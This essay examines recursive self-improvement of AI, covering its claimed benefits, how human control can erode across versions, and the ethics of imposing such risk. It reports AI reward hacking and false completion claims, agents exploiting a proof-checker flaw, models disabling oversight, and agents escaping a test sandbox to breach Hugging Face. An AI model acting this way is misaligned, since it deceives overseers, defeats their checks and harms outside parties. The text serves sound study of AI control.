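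A database search is an early step towards a treatment. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, and one of those years goes into finding a promising molecule. If AI cut that year to a day, patients would still wait about nine years unless AI also sped up the laboratory work and the trials.

### Economic growth

New ideas drive much of long-run economic growth, so AI that produced useful ideas faster could raise incomes for a long time. In Hyperdimensional, Ball compares weak recursion to compound growth. He worries that the AI safety movement will follow the climate movement, which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth and energy use in general. Klainerman imagines cheap, capable robots giving ordinary people the kind of help that only aristocrats once had, if access is widely shared.

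The effect should appear early in software, because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra work may go into better or more ambitious software, which a count of releases would not measure. But someone still has to decide what is worth building, test it and find people who want it, and if these steps do not speed up, more code brings only a modest gain to the economy.

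### Safety research and the cost of a ban

Ball defends weak recursion largely by arguing against a ban. He sees the practice as the historical norm, citing iron and railways. He also thinks a ban would sacrifice a great deal, because the most worrying abilities also have good uses. Skill in designing chemicals can lead to new materials, and synthetic biology is essential to the medical advances he expects. When an AI system finds a weakness in software, a hostile government may already know about it.

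Safety work would suffer as well. Ball says every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI. Companies use it to watch other AI agents for misbehaviour, strengthen their own computer security, and study how models work inside and how to align them. OpenAI also says AI is speeding up parts of its research on creating and aligning future models, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*.

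Another small test from mathematics involved AI checking AI's work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed. OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on AI models, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions still held.

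These cases support Ball's view that AI can be valuable for oversight. They also show how easily it can give false reassurance, since three reviews in a row wrongly reported no errors. Experts could at least confirm the errors in these proofs, but alignment research often has no equally firm standard for identifying mistakes.

Ball's historical argument is less persuasive. Iron and railways show that weak recursion is common, but they developed over generations, and iron could not take over the smith's judgement. Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster AI progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen, and could make the top systems considerably more dangerous. The historical examples offer little guidance on managing either.

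Ball's point about safety tools is a strong argument against a ban on all use of AI in AI research, but not every critic wants such a ban. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which Ball also opposes. A ban limited to full autonomy could leave monitoring and security tools in place. Allowing safety research while restricting other AI research would be harder because, as Ball notes, studying how models work and how to align them can also make them more capable.

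### National and commercial advantage

The US government already treats the most capable models as a matter of national security. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models on those grounds, according to The Dialog. Ball thinks people who want to restrict weak recursion overlook what the United States could lose in geopolitical competition.

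How much a faster loop would help a country depends on what kind of technology AI is. Lee and Thompson describe this disagreement in the debate about selling American chips to China. Opponents of the sales see AI as potentially the most important military and surveillance technology of the century and want to protect America's lead. Supporters compare AI to electricity and think the winner will be the country whose technology the rest of the world builds on. A loop that extends a lead by a few months could be very valuable if AI is mainly a weapon, but data centres and customers may matter more if it is more like electricity.

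A faster loop gives a company better products sooner, and gives its researchers models that competitors do not have. But a competitor with an equally fast loop would cancel out the advantage. Unlike a cure for a disease, this gain also puts rivals at a disadvantage. It gives a company or a government a reason to build this kind of AI, but everyone else has much less reason to want it built.

### Whether closely directed tools would be enough

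None of the scientific results described above required an AI that designs its own successor. One agent can write a proof, and 950 agents can search a database, while people still control how the next model is built. A society could therefore give AI a good deal of autonomy in other tasks but much less in developing new AI.

Some results needed little autonomy of either kind. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said that mathematicians had used its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window to help write six papers that solved five open problems. Klainerman considers only this kind of arrangement acceptable. In his own research, he sets the goals and judges the results, while AI explains papers, checks calculations and tests examples. He also proposes an academic consortium, which would address Mestre's complaint too,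 to give scientists powerful AI tools and guarantee that nobody trains models on their unpublished ideas without consent.

Six papers are far fewer than 722. But Klainerman argues that AI can already produce papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them, and that OpenAI's release left most of that work to the mathematical community. If checking is what limits progress, producing papers more slowly under close direction may delay science very little.

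Supporters of self-design could reply that directed tools are good partly because AI helped build them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this is increasingly true. But people directed that work, so it supports the case for weak recursion. Strong recursion would add speed once human researchers became the bottleneck and perhaps, as Clune hopes, designs that people would never have thought of. Of the four gains, a lead over rivals depends most on that extra speed. New treatments would still have to go through trials, and a monitoring tool needs to be capable but need not design its successor.

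Klainerman doubts that self-designing AI would produce the unfamiliar designs. Present systems optimise objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective could have led anyone to calculus, or from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. If he is right, self-designing machines would mostly produce more of what directed tools already offer. Otherwise, they could produce something that directed tools cannot, but people might have less say in its purpose. Jonathan Zittrain, a law and computer science professor interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), notes that people may ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". After several generations, the systems might no longer be optimising for the cures that justified building them.

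### Motives and evidence

The people who estimate these gains often have something to gain themselves. Clune is open about his curiosity, which can make a project seem worthwhile before anyone has assessed its risks. Careers can have a similar effect, because a researcher who has spent years on an idea has reason to hope it works and gets noticed. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrongly wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions that the keeper of a list of the problems had missed. The researchers involved admitted the mistake.

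Money adds to the pressure. Salvaggio mentions METR's report on Anthropic, which Anthropic commissioned, alongside the company's plan to sell shares that same month at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician suggests that the October manuscripts may help OpenAI look close to human-level AI before its planned stock market listing. Announcements can also move share prices before anyone has verified the claims. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after Anthropic's enzyme announcement, although nobody had shown that the enzyme edits genes.

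Critics have interests too. Many mathematicians fear for their profession, and Klainerman is defending the kind of work he has spent his career on. That doesn't refute his argument about checking, and the companies' claims should be judged by the same standard. OpenAI had much the same motives when it announced the unit distance result as when Weil made his mistaken claim, but outsiders checked the unit distance proof and it held up. Zittrain says that anyone with a firm timetable for self-improving AI strikes him as "deluded or selling something", but he also points out that some of the boldest predictions about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

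Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a claim on trust, as they do with an unpublished mathematical proof. Anyone with the right skills can check a published one, whoever wrote it. The advisory panel on mathematics that OpenAI set up urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, and not to use the results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published the October manuscripts without the prompts or the model's name. Later that month it announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them.

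## How human control can be lost over successive versions

The gains from self-designing AI depend on each new version continuing to do what people want. People lose control when they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system that acts against their interests. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a badly specified goal or a careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the system is neither conscious nor hostile. They also warn that evidence for one step towards disaster is not evidence for the whole sequence. For example, a model's cheating on a test does not show that it could stop people from switching it off.

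### Ceding control

Mitchell and colleagues claim that risk rises as people cede more control. They based this on a review of product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles about AI agents, examining how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. An inaccurate model that only summarises emails will produce a bad summary, but if the same model chooses which tools to use, it may choose the wrong one, and over many steps one error can lead to others.

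Below the highest level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. They lose this protection at the highest level, where an agent writes and runs its own code and may create security breaches they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American warning computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

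Adewumi and colleagues warn that a system may change its goal. They cite tests in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. A model's written reasoning may leave out what actually determined its answer, so a supervisor who reads it could miss a change in the model's goal.

Some researchers want fully autonomous agents because these might help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect any AI as capable as people to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AI that capable, and they find no clear benefit in giving up control entirely. Another objection is that developers can make AI friendly or rely on safety protocols. Adewumi and colleagues answer that developers already try both, and their models still sometimes deceive people or exploit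 flaws in how they are scored. They also dispute an argument based on Kant that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical, because human history gives little reason to believe this.

Neither paper measures how quickly risk grows with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues find that agents can become more useful as they gain autonomy, so a sceptic could accept their argument and still prefer an autonomous system where human error has serious consequences. Adewumi and colleagues cite an OECD count of AI incidents that rose from under 100 to over 600 after ChatGPT appeared, but the count relies on media reports and does not adjust for the growing number of people using AI. Adewumi and colleagues also leave developers to decide what "responsible human oversight" means in each application, so the oversight could be minimal.

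The argument is stronger for AI that builds AI than for a travel assistant, because a bad change to a training method can affect every later model, whereas a bad booking affects one trip.

### Selecting for the score

Developers cannot tell from a high score alone whether a new version is better at the task or has found another way to raise its score. For example, if a company wants good customer service and keeps whichever version of its software closes the most complaints, it could end up keeping a version that closes complaints without resolving them. It would then build the next version on that one.

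The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding program described earlier, cheated in a similar way. Its agents sometimes reported using tools they had not used, and Zhang and colleagues set the program to fix this. One version removed the markers the researchers used to detect false reports, and so received a perfect score without solving the problem.

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes related failures. The scores a system uses to accept its own changes can rise while its correctness on outside measures falls. If the system can also revise its tests, a higher score may only mean that the tests have changed. Even without cheating, harmless-looking training data or accumulated experience can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

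Cheating appears to get worse as tasks get harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Anthropic and OpenAI on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of attempts. These tasks are extreme cases, because an honest system could only report failure, but some research problems also turn out to have no solution.

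Sceptics can reply that the remedy is better tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, AI agents trained other models to be less prone to ten faults, including deception and flattery. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. When they optimised for three to five different tests of the same fault, it carried over to a test the agents had never seen.

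Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and detected cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers excluded these runs. Careful design can therefore make successful cheating rarer, but a loop that tries thousands of changes may start building on a cheat if just one scores well and goes undetected.

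### Faults that pass to the next version

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both a working agent and its own method of revising. Roesner and Kohno added tasks involving untrusted security certificates to the system's benchmark. Programs normally check these certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless, unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

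Small risks can add up over generations. Suppose a developer wants every version to report its mistakes honestly, and each new version keeps this property with probability 0.95. If the generations are independent and a lost property never returns, the probability that it survives 20 generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

Suppose the developer adds a check that catches nine failures in ten and repairs every one it catches. The chance of losing the property in one generation falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the probability that it survives 20 generations rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 0.90. This is a large improvement, but it leaves roughly a one in ten chance that the property disappears unnoticed. To raise the probability of survival to 0.99, the check would have to catch 99 failures in 100.

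The assumption of independence is doubtful. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents may share training data, methods and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If a model checks a successor from the same family, both may have the same blind spots. A check that catches nine in ten faults could then be one that always catches nine kinds of fault and always misses a tenth. Repeating the check 20 times would not catch the tenth kind, so those faults would accumulate.

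The check may also become less effective as the systems get harder to understand. If it caught nine failures in ten for the first ten generations but only half for the next ten, the probability that human control survives all twenty would be about 0.74, compared with 0.90 if the check had stayed as effective as it was at the start.

Dependence between generations can also help. If each version reliably passes a sound design to the next, the risk may be concentrated at the beginning. In the extreme case, the only risk would be a 5% chance of a fault in the first version, and the property would survive all 20 generations with probability 0.95 even without a check. The figure of 0.36 illustrates how risks compound and is not a forecast.

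Sceptics can also point out that if a fault appears in version 12, the developer can return to version 11 or train a new model without the faulty component. This works if someone notices the fault, can tell when it entered, and is willing to give up the improvements made since. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to change its own auditing or rollback procedures could undermine this remedy too.

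### A hundred agents and one proof checker

Even a good check offers little protection if work arrives faster than anyone can act on what the check finds. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment showing how quickly this can happen. According to the technology site tbreak, they had 100 AI agents take part in a simulated scientific conference. All the agents used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same core instructions, but had different mathematical specialities.

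The agents had 71 mathematical problems to solve, some still open. They could use a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for complaints. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the system would reject attempts. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) ("Google detected that its AI cheats when it tries to solve mathematical problems") reports that the agents solved 37 in the first hour.

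Then one agent found a flaw in the proof-checking program that let agents turn a difficult problem into one that was trivial to prove. The shared library accepted the false proofs automatically, so other agents could read them and learn the trick. Within 27 minutes, the agents had claimed the remaining 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Response to the flaw | Share of agents |
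|---|---|
| Exploited it deliberately | 9% |
| Resisted at first, then exploited it | 5% |
| Refused to use it, and in some cases reported it | 24% |
| Did not notice it | 62% |

The agents that objected checked suspicious proofs, warned others and proposed repairs. Some refused to submit more work. But they could not remove false proofs, and nobody was watching the complaints channel continuously, according to Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos* ("Google's AI learned to cheat at solving mathematical problems"). The information needed to stop the cheating therefore did not reach anyone who could act on it in time.

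The experiment has clear limits. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, notes that the researchers called the checker lightweight and that it did not fully test whether a proof established the intended statement, so a stronger checker might have blocked the trick. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the work as a case study rather than a benchmark, so the percentages may not apply to other groups of agents. The agents were also solving mathematical problems, not designing their successors.

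The agents behaved very differently even though they were built on the same model, so shared weights do not guarantee identical mistakes. This gives some hope that AI can help supervise AI. But most of the agents noticed nothing wrong, so their silence would have been poor evidence that the proofs were sound.

Supporters of faster development can reply that people do not have to review everything, because they can inspect a sample, let software handle routine checks, and stop accepting new work when complaints build up. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a widening gap between AI's abilities and people's means of control does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because safeguards may still be stronger than necessary. Control depends on whether people can recognise a dangerous process while they can still interrupt it.

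That may be difficult in research, where checking can be the slow step, as Klainerman argued about mathematics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. A developer could let unreviewed work pile up, slow the system down, or have AI do more of the reviewing. The last option preserves speed but makes the quality of the review depend on the AI reviewers.

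### When approval becomes a formality

A person may keep the right to refuse a new version but lose the ability to judge it. Conitzer, who made this point with his example of a judge and an opaque bail program, also considers the popular answer of letting AI carry out alignment research. If people cannot understand the next system, perhaps a trustworthy AI can make sure it is safe.

Conitzer thinks fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI that takes it over would itself be alignment research. It would be the last such research people did, and everything afterwards would depend on their having done it well. He doubts that they could, because they do not yet understand which dangers to prepare for. In the past two years, leading models have failed in ways he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. People could respond to new surprises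 while they were still involved in the research, but not after handing it over.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a similar concern with a different argument. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not secretly trying to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, one generation of AI helps people assess whether the next is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new generation, which helps assess the one after it. People gradually hand over more of the research to AI.

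The plan could fail because much alignment research, unlike coding, is hard to check. Experts have to judge whether a model's honesty in a test shows that it will be honest when it has real power. They may disagree, or share the same mistaken assumption.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if every paper relies on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 20%. A reviewer who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

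Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make errors that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And because AI can produce far more research than people can, reviewers may have to hurry.

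Scientists often correct their mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theoretical work. But developers might correct a mistake about a dangerous AI system only after they had deployed it.

The strongest reply builds on Ball's point that safety work already relies on AI. If AI also speeds up the development of new models, safety research may be able to keep up only with AI's help. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, found that the best AI-designed methods outperformed the best human proposals on all seven faults that had human proposals. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

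Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct contest. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing the results. The AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it looks better than it would on a repeat test.

The team also tried the approach on a model much closer to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's alignment scores after only about 2,400 training examples. One AI model thus helped to align another, though the scores covered only the ten faults in the study.

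Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because existing tests can measure them. They accept Bowkis and colleagues' warning about work that is harder to judge, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. AI may already be good at reducing a fault that people have defined, but still unreliable at deciding which faults matter or whether the evidence as a whole justifies deployment.

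In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the code for rule-breaking. The two copies could have shared blind spots, and the cheating rate of 2.4% includes only what the researchers detected. But the computer's operating system also kept the final test data out of the agents' reach, and that protection did not depend on an AI model's judgement.

Other evidence suggests that AI is not ready to take over the harder work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents attempted research questions from two human-written papers. The original authors scored the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6 and rejected both, criticising weak reasoning and badly motivated experiments. This supports scepticism about rapid self-improvement, since such systems are unlikely to design much better successors alone, and experts could still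 recognise poor work.

That is only partly reassuring. One reviewer, David Africa, found that the writing often obscured what the agents had done and learned. Both reviewers had written the original papers, so they knew the subject unusually well, and each had only one paper to examine in depth. A reviewer at an AI company might have neither advantage.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing review procedures before anyone relies on them. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with an AI's help. This would show which errors escape and which procedures catch them. Procedures that pass the test might still not work on much more capable systems, but a failed test would be a good reason not to hand over the decision.

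Conitzer agrees that some automated alignment research would be better than none if recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway. He compares relying on such research for safety to a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football. His impression is that even enthusiasts do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mitchell and her co-authors worked there when they wrote their paper against fully autonomous agents. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the agents coordinated through message boards they set up.

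Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

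The breach shows that agents pursuing a score can cause harm outside a laboratory, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them or notice quickly what they are doing. It is weaker evidence about self-designing systems, because the agents were not training their successors and the incident did not show a fault passing from one generation to another. METR's account also gives no reason to think that the agents wanted to escape human control for its own sake. OpenAI contained them and later paused some of its training for two weeks, so people had not permanently lost control.

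A sceptic could therefore treat the Hugging Face breach as a serious but familiar security failure, made more likely because the test involved hacking. In self-design, however, AI agents doing the research would need access to code, computing power and experiments on future models. If they evaded their restrictions, they could affect what the next model learns. The breach makes this easier to imagine, but does not show how likely it is.

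The agents' private communication particularly worried Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), he warns that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop goals that conflict with what people want. According to The Indian Express, the DeepMind researchers think cutting off all contact between agents would encourage them to find hidden channels, and they recommend channels that people can monitor and audit. But their own experiment had such channels, and the false proofs still spread through them while the complaints went unanswered.

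## What is owed to people exposed to the risk

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in. A loss of control over self-designing AI could likewise affect everyone alive without their consent. A few companies decide how fast to go ahead. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who can refuse the drug or leave, the rest of the world cannot opt out, because no country would be beyond the reach of a global catastrophe.

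This objection can hold even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more from the factory than it loses in health, but the neighbours bear the entire health risk and receive only a small share of the gains. Comparing only the totals hides this, because it lets one person's gain make up for another person's danger.

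### Why strict consent asks too much

The simplest remedy would be to require everyone's consent. *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, which the historian Michael Bess published on his website, sets an equally strict standard. It argues that a truly autonomous machine would find ways around any control its builders imposed, so nobody should create one until they are "completely certain" that it would do no harm.

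Taken literally, neither standard allows much. No new aircraft or medicine is completely certain to be safe. Every driver slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, so if everyone's consent were required, any pedestrian could veto all driving. Hansson points out that people could block each other in this way until society came to a standstill. A patient waiting for a cure could also veto a delay to AI, so strict consent might forbid both going ahead and waiting.

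One could instead ignore risks below some limit. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed limits for a risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. But the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a theory of rights offers no principled way to choose a limit, since stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Developers of self-designing AI would also struggle to show that their risk was below the limit, because they have no past cases from which to estimate it.

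### What a weaker version requires

Hansson keeps the right not to be put at risk by others, but allows good enough reasons to override it. A risk could be acceptable if it belongs to a social system that works to the advantage of each person it endangers. If others could endanger a woman only when each act brought her more gain than risk, driving would be banned, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for her. But she does gain from a system in which everyone, including her, may drive. People can also exchange different risks. For example, she may live near a factory whose products she never buys, and buy products from a factory near someone else.

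A very unfair society could meet that condition. Hansson imagines one with a protected upper class and a lower class that does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore also requires the system to be equitable, so that each person receives a fair share of the advantages.

Self-designing AI does not clearly meet this standard. Drivers endanger each other, but only a few companies can build the most capable AI, so most people would have to get their share of the benefits in some other form, such as better medicine or higher incomes. A global catastrophe would kill a farmer without an internet connection as well as an AI company's shareholder, but the shareholder would have gained far more beforehand. Smaller harms, such as lost jobs, would fall on some people much more than others. Developers can reply that cheap medicines would eventually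 reach the farmer too, which may be true, but he has no way to make developers deliver them.

People also need a say in the decision, because they disagree about what share is fair and how likely a catastrophe is. AI companies have a stake in the answers, so they should not settle these questions alone. Experts cannot simply settle them either, because, as Hansson notes, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else. People can have a say without having a veto. For example, residents who lose a vote on a new airport can still press for limits on night flights and vote out the politicians who approved it. People outside the United States have no comparable power over American AI companies.

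This weaker version does not forbid self-designing AI, but it requires developers to explain why it is acceptable to put the farmer at risk. Showing that humanity as a whole will probably benefit is not enough.

### Judging a risk before or after it falls

According to contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whether an action is right depends on whether one can justify it to each person it affects. People may object only on their own behalf, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. Some contractualists weigh objections by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer (the *ex ante* view), while others weigh them by what happens to people afterwards (the *ex post* view).

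*Contractualism and social risk* (Johann Frick, 2015) defends the *ex ante* view with a case that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) works through in numbers. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The risky one gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

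Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Each child's prospects are then worth 8 with the safe vaccine and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with the risky one, so the risky vaccine is better for every child before the outcomes are known. But about 1,000 children will die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had. The *ex post* view, which judges by outcomes, therefore favours the safe vaccine.

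Most people would probably side with Frick here, since parents already accept vaccines that have rare fatal side effects. But *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes a rule that would force a few people, chosen at random, to undergo dangerous medical experiments. Beforehand, everyone might expect to gain from the rule, yet forcing the experiments on those few seems wrong.

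Rüger raises another problem. Suppose a test identifies 1,000 children for whom a vaccine will not work, and the laboratory then loses their names. Frick's view would forbid the vaccine while the list existed but permit it once the list was lost, even though the same children would die. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes reducing a complaint only when the risk itself is smaller, not when people merely do not know who will suffer, so losing the list should make no difference. Suikkanen would let people object to both the harm they suffer and the risks they had to live with.

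*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) warns that the *ex post* view makes most public policy hard to justify, while a purely *ex ante* view may turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

An AI catastrophe would also differ from the vaccine case because it could kill everyone together. The children's fates are independent, so about 1,000 die and 999,000 live. If they all shared one fate, there would be a 99.9% chance that everyone lived and a 0.1% chance that everyone died. Each child's prospects would still be worth 9.99, so the two gambles would be equally good on the *ex ante* view. Many people would find the shared gamble worse because it could leave no survivors.

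### People not yet born

The philosopher Hans Jonas treated ensuring humanity's survival as a duty in its own right. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology had given people power over the distant future, and that they must not endanger the continuation of genuine human life. He accepted that people may risk their own lives, but not that any generation may risk the existence of all later ones, however great the potential benefit. When the stakes are this high, Jonas wanted decision-makers to give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success.

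Contractualists find it harder to explain such a duty, because people who never exist cannot complain. Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that improving the very far future should be a leading moral priority. Longtermists usually appeal to the enormous number of people who may live in the future, but contractualists do not add up different people's claims.

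Jonas's duty avoids this problem, but only for those who accept that humanity's survival matters apart from its value to particular people. Failures short of extinction would leave people who could complain. If developers hand control to systems that nobody can correct, people in 2100 will live with a decision they had no part in and cannot reverse. Delaying AI could also harm future people, but usually less. If a cure arrives ten years late, later generations still have it, whereas a loss of control could be permanent.

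### Robots that evolve

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) examines these duties for robots that reproduce and evolve outside a computer simulation. The cycle would match the one described earlier for simulated robots, except that a factory with 3D printers and robot arms would build each new design. Engineers would design the process that produces the robots, but not the robots themselves. In 2021 the team expected the first such systems within a decade. According to Nitschke and Eiben, real robots did not yet seem able to reproduce and evolve in 2022.

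Such robots could be dangerous even without human-level intelligence. Eiben and colleagues worry that the robots might multiply like locusts and use up energy or raw materials. Robots selected for success at a task might dismantle houses for the stone. They might also become so capable that they gradually take over decisions about how people live.

The main proposal is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. Its staff could limit the number of robots, check each design file before building the robot, test the new robots, and shut down reproduction in an emergency. Eiben and colleagues also suggest using simulations to predict how the robots will evolve, and giving robots built-in values, such as having no wish to reproduce elsewhere. Evolution could remove those values, so staff would have to check for them in every new robot.

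These controls could still fail. Robots might stop reporting what they do, so Eiben and colleagues suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's. The robots might also find a way to reproduce outside the facility, though people could make this harder by controlling the supply of an essential ingredient. Evolution might favour big eyes or pleasant sounds, because people would be reluctant to switch such robots off. The team adds that people may come to see evolved robots as a form of life that deserves some protection, in which case using the emergency switch would raise a moral question.

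Central reproduction would be harder to enforce for software than for robots. A robot needs parts and a factory, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, which is the closest equivalent to the robots' facility. Inspectors there could check a new model before its release, but they might miss later changes to its scaffold.

### Responsibility for a design nobody made

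If an evolved robot injures someone, it may be unclear who is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. Learning machines can behave in ways their makers could neither predict nor control, and people are usually held responsible only for what they could at least partly control. Self-design could widen the gap. A fault in version 12 of an AI system might come from a training method that version 7 invented, version 10 altered and a busy manager approved.

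Eiben and colleagues point out that responsibility also includes preventing harm. They use a test from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, under which a system must follow human interests and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and why it matters morally. Monitoring could help with the first requirement, but nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second.

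But this gap can be avoided. A zoo is responsible for the harm its tiger does if it leaves the gate open, even though it cannot predict what the tiger will do. Similarly, a law could make companies pay for harm caused by any system descended from theirs, whether or not they could have foreseen the harm.

Contractualists disagree about what would justify such payments. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims of acceptable risks should receive compensation. If the risk was justified to a person beforehand, it is hard to see what she can still demand when it harms her. In any case, compensation works only for limited harms. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no survivors to compensate, so the duty to prevent one matters much more.

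### The interest in self-government

Eiben and colleagues regard losing control as a harm in itself, because it undermines people's autonomy. Robots could treat people kindly and still run their lives, much as parents decide where a small child may go. Adewumi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel less in charge as AI becomes more autonomous.

People already leave many decisions to doctors and pilots, often gladly, but a patient can still ask for a second opinion or find another doctor. If AI ran research and the economy so well that nobody could judge or replace it, people would lose that option, even if they were healthier and richer. Some might accept this, but they would be deciding for everyone else too.

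### People who are ill now

Caution can also harm people. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* asks what one could say to a desperately poor person who may die because donors moved money from malaria prevention to reducing existential risks. A woman with an incurable cancer could ask people who want to delay AI what they would say to her. If Amodei is right about AI's promise for medicine, she might die of a disease that faster development would have cured.

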